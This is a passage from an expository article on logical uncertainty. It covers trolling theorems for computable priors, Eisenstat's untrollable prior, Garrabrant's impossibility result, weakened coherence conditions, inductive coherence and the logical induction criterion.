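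One proposal is to start with probabilities assigned without regard to logic and condition them on each theorem once a program has proved it. *The Two-Update Problem, Part 2* first considers giving every sentence probability 1/2, independently of all the others. Learning that one sentence is true would then leave the probabilities of the others unchanged, so the prior has to relate sentences to one another. Propositional logic, which covers "not", "and", "or" and "if", provides such relations, and a program can check them with truth tables.

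For example, we can toss a fair coin for each basic sentence, meaning one that is an equation or begins with a quantifier, and let truth tables determine the rest. This coin prior is computable, meets the coherence conditions for propositional logic, and gives positive probability to every sentence that truth tables alone do not refute. It uses no arithmetic, so "0 = 0" and "0 = 1" both start at 1/2.

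Conditioning the prior on finitely many theorems gives another computable assignment, in which those theorems have probability 1. If PA proves that φ and ψ are incompatible, then "not both φ and ψ" is a theorem, and once the reasoner learns it, the probability of "φ or ψ" is the sum of their probabilities. If the values converged as the list of theorems grew, the limit would therefore be coherent over PA. The impossibility theorem does not rule out such a limit, because none of the computable assignments along the way is coherent over PA, and the limit need only be limit computable.

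### Moving a probability with true theorems

Let A and B be basic sentences, and suppose the reasoner learns "A implies B".

| Combination | Before | After learning "A implies B" |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| A and not B | 1/4 | 0 |
| not A and B | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| not A and not B | 1/4 | 1/3 |

The probability of A falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and that of B rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Lowering the probability of A can be sensible. For example, someone might doubt the axiom of choice after learning that it implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, which says that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size.

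But B can also be a trivial truth that the prior does not treat as certain. Let A be a sentence that PA leaves undecided. PA proves "A implies 0 = 0", "A implies 1 = 1", "A implies 2 = 2" and so on. Each of these theorems halves the odds of A, so its probability falls to 1/3, 1/5 and 1/9, and after ten of them it is 1/1025. An adversary can then switch to "not A implies 10 = 10" and similar theorems, which double the odds. Twenty of these bring the probability of A up to 1024/1025, even though all thirty theorems hold whether or not A is true.

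The effect depends on the order of the proofs. If the reasoner later learns "0 = 0", the theorem "A implies 0 = 0" no longer matters, because "0 = 0" already implies it. A reader of Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* asked what would happen if the theorem prover always found "not A implies B" right after "A implies B". Under the coin prior, the probability of A would return to 1/2 each time, because the two theorems together imply B.

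Teaching the prior some arithmetic in advance would stop these particular tricks, but Demski's theorem shows that others always remain. He credits the version for propositional logic mainly to Garrabrant. It applies to any assignment P that meets three conditions:

- P is computable.
- P is coherent with respect to propositional logic.
- P gives no theorem of PA probability 0.

The reasoner is assumed to change her probabilities only by conditioning on theorems.

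The key lemma is that if P(A) is positive, some theorem B has P(B | A) below 0.6. Suppose instead that every theorem had conditional probability at least 0.6 given A. The negation of a refuted sentence is a theorem, so every refuted sentence would have conditional probability at most 0.4. An algorithm could then separate the theorems from the refuted sentences by estimating each sentence's conditional probability to within 0.05 and comparing the estimate with 1/2. No algorithm can do this, as the diagonal argument showed.

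The published lemma has 1/2 in place of 0.6. Its proof needs an algorithm that can tell whether a real number is greater than 1/2, which is impossible using approximations if the number is exactly 1/2. Leaving a gap between 0.4 and 0.6 avoids this problem and weakens the result only slightly.

The adversary now shows the reasoner "A implies B", which is a theorem because B is. "A and (A implies B)" is equivalent to "A and B", and "not A" already implies "A implies B". The new odds of A are therefore

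P(A and B) / P(not A) = P(B | A) × P(A) / P(not A).

The new odds of A are less than 0.6 times the old odds. The updated assignment still meets the three conditions, so the adversary can find another theorem and repeat the step. Ten repetitions lower the probability of A from 1/2 to below 0.007. To raise the probability of A, the adversary does the same to "not A". A program can find suitable theorems by going through the theorems of PA and estimating P(B | A) for each theorem B until one estimate is clearly below 0.6.

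To make the probability of A oscillate forever, the adversary must also keep it from getting stuck at 0 or 1. The three conditions do not guarantee this, since P could give the consistent sentence "A and B" probability 0. It is enough that P gives positive probability to every sentence consistent with PA, as the coin prior does. The adversary can then insert extra theorems into any list of theorems, and at stage n push the probability of A first below 1/n and then above 1 − 1/n. Every theorem still appears eventually, but the probability of A never converges.

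The problem also affects provable sentences. If A has a very long proof, the adversary can make the reasoner almost certain that A is false before the proof arrives.

### A fixed list that defeats every such prior

In *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It*, the adversary can go through all the theorems t₁, t₂, t₃, … instead of looking for ones that the reasoner doubts. It shows the reasoner "A implies t₁", "A implies t₂" and so on. After n steps, the odds of A are the original odds multiplied by the probability, given A, that t₁ to tₙ are all true.

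Suppose this probability stayed above some positive bound. If we chose the truth values of all sentences at random according to P, given A, we would have a positive chance of getting every theorem of PA right, in which case the sentences chosen as true would form a completion of PA. P is computable, so a program could make these choices by tossing coins. But such a program almost surely computes no completion of PA, so the odds of A must tend to 0.

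This happens even if the reasoner has much more computing power than the adversary and can recognise the pattern in the list. She could avoid it by proving the theorems before the adversary presents them, but then the order of her own search matters. Demski worries mainly that a reasoner's own theorem prover might find proofs in a misleading order, even without an adversary.

Demski first proved the theorem for a prior that conditions on "PA proves φ" instead of on φ. *Naturalistic Logical Updates* proposed this prior so that a proof found by another computer would count exactly as much as one the reasoner found herself. The prior draws random sentences and keeps those consistent with GLS, a logic of provability in which everything provable is true. GLS is decidable, unlike PA, so the prior is computable. The paper left open whether the prior's probabilities converge, and the theorem shows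 that they need not. In this version, the adversary lowers the probability of "PA does not refute A". In GLS, A implies this sentence, so the probability of A must fall too.

Giving up conditioning would avoid the manipulation, but *All Mathematicians are Trollable* gives a reason to keep it. If a reasoner expects to respond to proofs in some other way, her present probabilities may favour changing that response in advance. *Questioning GLS-Coherence* later criticised this kind of argument because the calculations a reasoner will make in response to a proof may be too complicated for her to predict now.

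Another suggestion, from a discussion at MIRI, was that the reasoner should consider where her information comes from. If someone shows us coloured balls from a pit, what we should conclude about the colours in the pit depends on whether they draw the balls at random or choose them deliberately.

### Conditioning on having been shown a sentence

Sam Eisenstat found a prior that takes the source into account and resists the manipulation. The prior, described in *An Untrollable Mathematician*, uses the random-sentence process, again with a positive weight w(φ) for each sentence φ, but checks only for propositional consistency. Eisenstat treats the sequence of kept sentences as the list shown to the reasoner. When she sees a proof of φ at step n, she conditions on the event "the n-th sentence shown is φ", which contains more information than φ itself.

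A program can compute these probabilities to any accuracy. It uses truth tables to check whether a sentence is still allowed, so it doesn't need to search for proofs. It can also calculate from w(φ) how many draws to consider.

Conditioning on the sentences shown so far has the same effect as restarting the process with those sentences as axioms. As in the earlier four-sentence example, starting from an axiom can give different probabilities from conditioning on its truth, and here that difference prevents the manipulation.

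To compare the two, suppose the process draws A and ¬A with weight 1/4 each, B₁ and ¬B₁ with weight 1/8 each, B₂ and ¬B₂ with weight 1/16 each, and so on. The implications "A implies B₁", "A implies B₂" and the rest have weights so small that we can ignore any further draws of them. The table gives the probability of A after the reasoner learns the first k implications.

| Implications learned | Conditioning on their truth | Conditioning on having been shown them |
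|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.417 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.380 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.347 |

Conditioning on the truth of the implications discards every case in which the process makes A true and some listed Bᵢ false, so each implication halves the odds of A. In the last column, the process continues from the implications, and if it draws A next, it must make all the listed Bs true. The probability of A then falls only towards (ln 2)/2, or about 0.347.

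The same reasoning gives a lower bound on the probability of any sentence, for any order of proofs. As long as φ is propositionally consistent with the sentences shown so far, the next sentence is φ with probability at least w(φ), so the probability of φ is at least w(φ). If ¬φ is also consistent with them, the probability of φ is at most 1 − w(¬φ).

### Why the values converge

These bounds alone would allow the probability of φ to swing forever. To prove convergence, we therefore have to show that theorems presented very late barely change that probability. For one step of the proof, we can use a cleaner version supplied by a commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician*.

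For any small ε > 0, there is a finite set F of sentences, including φ, such that the sentences outside F have total weight less than w(φ) · ε/2. In repeated draws, φ then comes up before any sentence outside F with probability greater than 1 − ε/2. By the time φ comes up, the process has either kept it or ruled it out. So with high probability, the process settles φ using only the sentences it has been given and draws from F.

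The draws from F that it can keep depend only on which combinations of truth values for the sentences in F are still possible. There are finitely many combinations, so after some step N, new theorems rule out no more of them. From then on, the probability of φ can change by at most ε/2. Since ε can be as small as we like, the values converge.

If the reasoner eventually sees every theorem of PA, the limit is coherent over PA and does not depend on the order of the proofs. When PA refutes a combination, the combination's negation is a theorem, so the reasoner eventually sees it and rules the combination out. The remaining combinations are exactly those consistent with PA. The limit is therefore the random-sentence prior over PA with the same weights, and it has all the limitations of that prior. If the reasoner sees only the theorems of pure logic, the limit is coherent over bare logic.

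No algorithm can say how large N has to be for each sentence and each ε, because the limit would then be computable.

### What Eisenstat's prior leaves unsolved

The lower bound is very small for most sentences. A commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* observed that for any ε > 0, only finitely many sentences can have weight above ε, so the bounds allow the probabilities of all the others to be manipulated across nearly the whole range from 0 to 1. Because the probabilities converge, each one makes only finitely many swings of any given size, but nobody can calculate when the last swing will happen.

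The prior also learns very little from the sentences it is shown, and it resists misleading evidence partly because it ignores patterns that a good reasoner would use. Another commenter called this resistance to manipulation "a bit cheaty", because the prior treats future sentences as draws from the same fixed distribution whatever has come before. If an adversary shows it only blue balls, the probability it assigns to another blue one does not rise. Correct predictions also barely raise the probability of a general law, since the weights of the law and its negation stay in the same ratio however many instances are shown.

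*Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* describes a process intended to add this kind of learning. The process draws programs that accept or reject a list of sentences within a time limit that depends on the list's length. If the programs disagree about whether to add φ or ¬φ next, the process picks one with probability proportional to the total weight of the programs on that side, then removes the programs on the other side. Adding true theorems never removes a program that accepts all of them in time, so such programs should gain influence. Because every program has a time limit, the author expects the prior to remain computable.

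A program can accept every list so far and then reject both φ and ¬φ. The process must then drop the program, so the prior may become nearly certain that a rule that has always held will eventually fail. It is also unclear how to combine the method with ordinary sequence prediction. Even the original requirement of propositional consistency is demanding, because a prior that always respects propositional logic cannot be uncertain about a difficult logical puzzle, though people can be.

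### Certainty without proof

Trolling needs a computable prior, but a similar construction causes trouble even for priors that no algorithm can compute. Garrabrant (2015), in *No Good Logical Conditional Probability*, considers functions that give a probability P(s | T) to every sentence s and every consistent theory T, including theories whose axioms no program can list. He assumes the following:

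1. If T proves that exactly one of s₁, …, sₖ is true, their probabilities given T add up to 1.
2. P(s and r | T) = P(r | T) × P(s | T with r added).
3. If s proves every sentence in T, then adding T to a theory R does not lower the probability of s, so P(s | R and T) ≥ P(s | R).

Garrabrant proves that any such P must, for some theory, give probability 1 to a sentence that the theory does not prove.

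The proof starts with the empty theory T₀ and a sentence s that logic neither proves nor refutes. At each stage, we choose a sentence r such that the current theory Tₙ proves neither "s implies r" nor "s implies not r". By the first assumption, P(s | Tₙ) is the sum of the probabilities of "s and r" and "s and not r", so one of them is at most half of P(s | Tₙ). If that one is "s and r", we add "s implies r" to the theory, and otherwise we add "s implies not r". By the second assumption, this at least halves the odds of s, just as in the trolling theorem.

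Let T∞ be the theory that contains all the added sentences. It does not refute s, because we never added a sentence that conflicted with s and the earlier ones. It does not prove s either, because "not s" implies everything we added. For the same reason, by the third assumption, "not s" is at least as probable given T∞ as it was at every finite stage. If s started with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, its probability given T∞ is therefore 0, so "not s" has probability 1 even though T∞ does not prove it. If s started at 0 or 1, P already assigned probability 1 to an unprovable sentence.

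János Kramár objected in a comment that a good conditional probability need not handle arbitrary sets of axioms, and that T∞ may be a set no program can list. Benya Fallenstein replied with a version that uses a new predicate Q, where s is "0 has Q" and the sentences r are "1 has Q", "2 has Q" and so on. The only obstacle to listing T∞ would then be that P's probabilities for sentences about Q might not be computable. She still found this obstacle worrying in practice, because we would like to reason about computations too demanding for us to run.

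Another commenter, orthonormal, was not dismayed by the result because T∞ contains infinitely many sentences that are evidence against s under P. Charlie Steiner noted that the requirement is nearly the opposite of the Gaifman condition, which can require certainty without proof.

Garrabrant also asked whether the theorem still holds without the third assumption. Steiner proposed deriving that assumption from the other two, but Garrabrant replied that this works only when T is finite, and the last step of the proof adds infinitely many sentences at once. He suspected that the assumption could not be removed.

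The random-sentence process avoids the conclusion by violating the second assumption. If we define P(s | T) by running the process with T as its axioms, the first assumption holds, and only sentences that T proves have probability 1. But the second assumption fails because adding an axiom does not have the same effect as conditioning on it in the four-sentence example. Eisenstat's prior still follows the ordinary rule of conditioning because it conditions on events such as "the fifth sentence shown is r". These events are not sentences of the language, so Garrabrant's theorem does not cover them.

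## Which conditions a computable assignment can keep

No algorithm can meet the coherence conditions over PA, so computable probabilities must satisfy weaker ones. The betting argument for coherence suggests where to start weakening them. A bookmaker can exploit a bettor's incoherent prices only if he knows the logical relation they violate. *Logical Induction* credits the philosopher Ellery Eells with the point that a single logical fact the bettor doesn't know is enough for her to be exploited. If she buys and sells tickets on "the digit of π at position 10¹⁰⁰ is 7" for ten cents, she will lose to anyone who has worked out the digit, but few people would call her irrational for that.

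### Coherence over the inferences someone has made

The statistician I. J. Good proposed a weaker form of coherence for limited reasoners in 1950. Ian Hacking, in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), tied the conditions to what a person knows. Roughly, she must give a sentence probability 1 once she knows it is true, and once she knows two sentences are incompatible, the probability that one or the other is true must equal the sum of their probabilities. She has to meet more of these conditions as she proves more.

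Daniel Garber gave a version in 1983 that fits into ordinary probability theory. Take a language in which the reasoner sees only how "not", "and", "or" and "if" build sentences out of basic ones. For each pair of sentences A and B in this language, add a new basic symbol [A ⊢ B], which is meant to express that A logically implies B. Garber's two conditions on P are:

- P is coherent with respect to truth tables, with every new symbol counted as a basic sentence.
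- P(A and [A ⊢ B] and B) = P(A and [A ⊢ B]) for all A and B.

The second condition requires someone who is certain of A, and certain that A implies B, to be certain of B. If A implies B but she is not certain that it does, the condition does not require her to be certain of B.

For the digit of π, let ρ again be the conjunction of Robinson's seven axioms, and let B₀ to B₉ be the ten claims about the digit. Suppose she is certain that ρ is true, that exactly one of the ten claims is true, and that ρ implies exactly one of them. If she gives each symbol [ρ ⊢ B₀] to [ρ ⊢ B₉] probability 1/10, the second condition makes each claim at least as probable as its symbol. The probabilities of the ten claims add up to 1, so each is exactly 1/10. If a computer later finds that the digit is 7, she conditions on [ρ ⊢ B₇], and the probability of B₇ rises to 1.

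An algorithm can meet both conditions. It tosses a fair coin for each basic sentence of the original language, makes [A ⊢ B] false if A came out true and B false, and otherwise tosses another coin for [A ⊢ B]. But the conditions are very weak, since they allow this assignment to give probability 1/2 to the claim that "0 = 0" implies itself. They would also hold if [A ⊢ B] meant "B", so they don't ensure that the symbol stands for implication.

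Garber wanted to explain how a theory can gain support from facts that scientists already know. Astronomers had measured an anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for it. If A is the theory and B the anomaly, B already has probability 1, so conditioning on it doesn't change the probability of A. The new information was that B follows from A, written [A ⊢ B].

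Suppose A has probability 0.2, and [A ⊢ B] has probability 0.6 if A is true and 0.1 if A is false. Learning [A ⊢ B] then raises the probability of A to 0.6. If we swap the 0.6 and the 0.1, learning it lowers the probability of A to 0.04. Both assignments meet Garber's conditions, because the second condition holds automatically when B is certain. The second condition therefore gives no reason to expect the discovery to support the theory A.

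*Logical Induction* raises a similar objection to Hacking's approach. The approach relaxes the link between A and B until someone proves the implication, but it leaves open what the probabilities should be before then. Gaifman's *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004) works with a finite collection of sentences, and only deductions that stay inside the collection constrain the probabilities. This makes it possible to check the conditions, but the results depend on which sentences are in the collection.

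### Worlds that may be inconsistent

Mercier and colleagues end their 2026 paper by suggesting further research on probabilities defined over "impossible worlds", which are sets of sentences that need not be consistent. They would require only that P(B | A, A implies B) = 1, which is Garber's second condition with an ordinary "if" in place of his new symbol.

How much this permits depends on which axioms the reasoner is certain of. Let P(φ) be the probability that a randomly chosen world contains φ. The requirement then means that, with probability 1, a world that contains both A and "A implies B" also contains B. First-order logic needs no other rule of inference if its list of logical axioms is long enough.

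If the reasoner is certain of every axiom of logic and of PA, then with probability 1 the world contains every theorem of PA. If it also contains a sentence that PA refutes, it contains a contradiction, and since anything follows from a contradiction, it contains every sentence. All refuted sentences therefore have the same probability p, the probability that the world contains every sentence.

If p were below 1, an algorithm that computes P could separate the theorems, which have probability 1, from the refuted sentences, which have probability p. No algorithm can separate the two, so under these assumptions the only computable assignment gives every sentence probability 1.

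A computable assignment of this kind must therefore leave some axioms uncertain, as the coin prior of the previous section does. That prior meets the new requirement, which truth tables guarantee, but it gives probability only 3/4 to the logical truth "if every x equals 0, then S0 = 0". Another option is to distinguish between a sentence being true in a world and the reasoner having learned it, as Eisenstat's prior does. Mercier and colleagues may have something like this in mind, since they describe an agent who has learned A and "A implies B" as "capable of concluding" B. Their proposal would then need a rule for when the agent draws that conclusion, and they do not give one.

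### Constraints on the way to the limit

One can also require full coherence in the limit and weaken the requirement only for the approximations. On its own, coherence in the limit constrains the approximations very little. For example, a program that is coherent in the limit could still give each theorem in a series φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … the value 1/2 until it finds a proof, and find the proof of φₙ only at stage 2ⁿ.

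| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 8 | Stage 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ₁ | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| φ₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| φ₃ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| φ₄ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Every row reaches 1, as coherence in the limit requires. But the value of φₙ at stage n is 0.5 for every n, so the program never detects that all the sentences in the series are theorems.

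In August 2015, *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* proposed a condition called uniform coherence to rule this out. Garrabrant and colleagues published a revised version in 2016 as inductive coherence. Let Mₙ(φ) be the program's value for φ at stage n. A sequence of sentences is quickly computable if some machine prints the sentences in order and reaches the n-th one in a time polynomial in n. The program is inductively coherent over a theory T if:

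1. Mₙ(⊥) tends to 0, where ⊥ is a fixed contradiction.
2. Mₙ(φₙ) converges whenever the sequence φₙ is quickly computable and T proves that each sentence implies the next.
3. Mₙ(φₙ) + Mₙ(ψₙ) + Mₙ(χₙ) tends to 1 whenever the three sequences are quickly computable and T proves, for each n, that exactly one of the three sentences is true.

These conditions imply coherence in the limit, because a sequence that repeats the same sentence forever is quickly computable. The second condition makes the values of any single sentence converge. If φ is a theorem, applying the third condition to φ, ⊥ and ⊥ shows that its value tends to 1. If φ and ψ are incompatible, the values of φ, ψ and "neither" tend to a total of 1, and so do the values of "φ or ψ", "neither" and ⊥. Subtracting one total from the other gives additivity.

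Sequences that change with n provide the additional strength. Let f be any computable function, however fast-growing, and let φₙ be the sentence "PA has no proof of a contradiction of length up to f(n)". If PA is consistent, each φₙ is a theorem, since PA can check all the proofs up to that length. The check may take far too long to carry out, but φₙ is short because it can refer to f(n) through a program for f. The sequence is therefore quickly computable, and the third condition, applied to φₙ, ⊥ and ⊥, makes Mₙ(φₙ) tend to 1.

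A reader of the 2015 post objected that the condition forces certainty about true general statements, but withdrew the objection after a reply. Confidence that PA has no contradiction up to length f(n) can approach 1 as n grows while the probability of "PA is consistent" stays below 1.

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that if the sentences of a quickly computable sequence are mutually exclusive, Mₙ(φₙ) tends to 0. For example, let φₙ be "the shortest proof of a contradiction in PA has length n", and let ψₙ be "φ₁ or φ₂ or … or φₙ". Each ψₙ implies the next, so Mₙ(ψₙ) converges to some number p, and the value of "not ψₙ" tends to 1 − p. Exactly one of ψₙ₋₁, φₙ and "not ψₙ" is true, so the sum of their values at stage n tends to 1. If Mₙ(ψₙ₋₁) also tends to p, then Mₙ(φₙ) must tend to 0.

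The published proof does not address that last "if", but a sequence that uses ψₙ for even n and ψₙ₋₁ for odd n supplies the missing step. Its sentences still imply one another in order, so its values converge to the same limit along the even and odd stages.

The variant of Demski's prior that draws programs, with its approximation from the earlier section, is inductively coherent. This showed that a computable scheme of this kind exists, which answered a question raised in the 2015 post. Inductive coherence limits how many stages can pass before a pattern shows up in the values, but not how long those stages take to compute.

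### Prices that no fast program can exploit

Logical induction replaces the list of conditions with a single condition. It is modelled on the betting argument, but the bookmaker has limited computing power. On each day n, a program announces a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 for every sentence φ. A share in φ is worth one euro if φ is true and nothing if it is false. Meanwhile, a theorem prover adds to a list of theorems.

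A trader is a program that computes, in time polynomial in n, how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell on day n. The orders can depend on that day's prices and all earlier prices, but only continuously, so a tiny change in a price cannot turn a large purchase into a large sale.

To value a trader's shares in logical induction, we consider every assignment of truth values that truth tables allow, given the theorems proved so far. Some of these assignments contradict PA in ways the prover has not yet exposed, so logical induction used worlds that may be inconsistent. Mercier and colleagues suggested exploring such worlds ten years later, without discussing logical induction.

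A trader exploits the prices if his possible net gains, across all days and all the assignments still allowed on each day, have a lower bound but no upper bound. The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no trader of this kind exploits them.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents, and a trader buys one share every day. If the prover reaches this theorem on day 100, the trader's possible loss never exceeds 49.50 euros. From then on every share is worth one euro, and by day n he has gained n/2 euros. His gains have no upper bound, so these prices fail the criterion.

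Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose φ and ψ are undecidable in PA, but "φ or ψ" is a theorem, and shares in φ and ψ cost 20 and 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost 5 euros in total. Once the prover has proved "φ or ψ", at least one of the two sentences is true in every remaining assignment, so the shares are worth at least 10 euros. A trader who can repeat this purchase every day exploits the prices.

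*Logical Induction* proves that for every theory whose axioms a program can list, some computable sequence of prices satisfies the criterion. Many other properties follow from the criterion by describing a trader who would profit if the property failed. (The traders sketched here switch abruptly between buying and selling. The full proofs use continuous versions.)

Prices converge, for example. If the price of φ fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy low, sell high and gain at least 20 cents each time. The adversary therefore cannot keep these prices swinging forever by presenting theorems in a misleading order, as it can with a coin prior. The limiting prices are also coherent, because a trader could profit from any lasting mistake about a theorem or a sum, as in the two examples.

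The prices also reflect patterns before any proof is available. Take a slow program that always prints 0, 1 or 2, and suppose PA can prove this for each input by running the program but cannot prove the general statement. Let φₙ say that the program prints 0, 1 or 2 on input n. If the price of φₙ on day n were below 90 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy one share, wait for the proof, collect his profit and start again, never risking more than a euro. The same argument works for any threshold below a euro, so Pₙ(φₙ) tends to 1, even if the proof of φₙ arrives only on day 2ⁿ or much later. *Logical Induction* compares this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of them.

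Similarly, the prices on day n of "it prints 0", "it prints 1" and "it prints 2" for input n add up to a total that approaches 1 as n grows, even if nobody can tell which is true. Any prices that meet the criterion are inductively coherent, and they also reflect frequencies, which inductive coherence does not require. For example, if no fast method can pick out digits of π that are more likely than the rest to be 7, then in any quickly computable sequence of claims that particular digits are 7, the price of the n-th claim on day n approaches 0.1 as n grows.

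For every computable f, the probability assigned on day n to "PA has no proof of a contradiction of length f(n) or less" tends to 1 as n grows. The same holds for any consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, including set theory if it is consistent. A program could achieve this by assigning high probability to the consistency of every theory until it found a contradiction, but it would then do the same for an inconsistent theory whose contradictions it had not yet found. Under the criterion, the probability assigned on day n to "the n-th theory is inconsistent" tends to 1 for any quickly computable sequence of inconsistent theories.

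The general statement "PA is consistent" still has a limit below 1, because the limit is non-dogmatic. Suppose T does not refute φ but the price of φ tends to 0. A trader with one euro can spend 50 cents on a share when the price falls below 1/2, 25 cents on another when it falls below 1/4, and so on. He can never lose more than his euro. But there is always an allowed assignment that makes φ true and each of his shares worth one euro, so his possible gains have no upper bound. The limit must therefore be positive, and the same argument for ¬φ keeps the limit below 1 unless T proves φ.

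The limit also gives positive joint probability to the axioms of any listable theory consistent with T. One can therefore start with no axioms, condition on all of PA, and get prices that satisfy the criterion for PA. A random-sentence process that starts from bare logic may give PA's axioms a joint probability of 0.

### How this fits with the impossibility theorem

The prices on any single day are computable, so they cannot be coherent over PA. On any given day, the published algorithm assigns price 0 to all but finitely many sentences, and therefore to infinitely many theorems. The prices converge to a limit that is coherent but not computable.

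To apply the diagonal argument to each day, let χₙ be the sentence "the price of χₙ on day n is below 50 cents". PA can settle χₙ by running the algorithm, so a coherent price would be 0 or 1. If the price on day n were above 60 cents, χₙ would be false and a trader should sell it. If the price were below 40 cents, χₙ would be true and a trader should buy it. Neither can happen infinitely often, and the same holds for any margin, so the price of χₙ on day n tends to 1/2 as n grows. The price of each χₙ moves to 0 or 1 only on later days.

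*Logical Induction* also proves that no computable function bounds how long the price of a theorem takes to approach 1. Suppose one did, so that for each theorem φ and each ε > 0 it gave a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε. We could then test any sentence φ with two searches at once, one for a proof of φ and the other for an ε and a day, later than the one the function gives, when the price of φ is 1 − ε or less. If φ is a theorem, only the first search succeeds. If it is not, its limiting price is below 1, so the second search succeeds. This would decide which sentences are theorems of PA, which is impossible.

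The criterion guarantees nothing about any particular day. A sequence of prices that satisfies it would still do so if every price were set to 0 on day 23, or on each of the first million days. *Logical Induction* lists 17 properties that people have wanted from such a method and claims the first twelve for its algorithm. The algorithm does not satisfy the Gaifman condition, is far too slow for practical use, and cannot direct its computation towards the questions that matter for a decision.

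### Whether coherence is still the right ideal

Some philosophers, such as Carr, keep full coherence as the standard even though no machine can meet it. In *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (2021), Richard Pettigrew develops Hacking's idea into a version of probability theory that permits logical ignorance. His version still requires an ideal agent, with no limits on computation or memory, to be logically omniscient.

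Logical induction provides a further argument for this side. Its criterion uses only truth tables and the theorems proved so far, yet any prices that satisfy it approach coherence over the whole theory. A method that does not approach coherence must therefore make some mistake that a fast trader could exploit without limit.

Mercier and colleagues object that inquiry is supposed to start from a prior, so if reaching the prior takes an infinite computation, inquiry can never begin. Logical induction partly answers this objection, because it assigns a definite probability to every sentence on every day. It does not answer their complaint about missing rates of convergence, and the argument about waiting times shows that no algorithm satisfying the logical induction criterion can.

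A limited reasoner can also make her probabilities worse by imitating a coherent assignment. We can score her probabilities for the ten claims about the distant digit of π by adding up the squared differences between each probability and the claim's truth value, so a lower score is better. If she gives each claim 1/10, she scores 0.9 whatever the digit is. A coherent assignment over PA gives one claim probability 1 and the others 0. If she imitates this by picking a digit at random and becoming certain of it, she scores 0 one time in ten and 2 otherwise, an average of 1.8.

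Even a limit-computable assignment must be incoherent if it is right about every true Π1 sentence. Someone who cares mainly about sentences such as Goldbach's conjecture might reasonably accept the incoherence.

It seems fair to require a person's probabilities to be coherent over the relations she has already recognised. If she has proved that A and B are incompatible and still gives each of them 0.8, she can see that the two add up to more than 1. Coherence over everything PA proves works better as a test of methods, because a method whose limit is incoherent will be wrong about some theorem or some sum forever. But this test doesn't determine which of two methods with coherent limits gives the better estimate today. One might give each candidate for the distant digit of π a probability of 1/10, while the other favours small digits because their numerals are shorter. Both can still assign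 the correct value once they find the proof.
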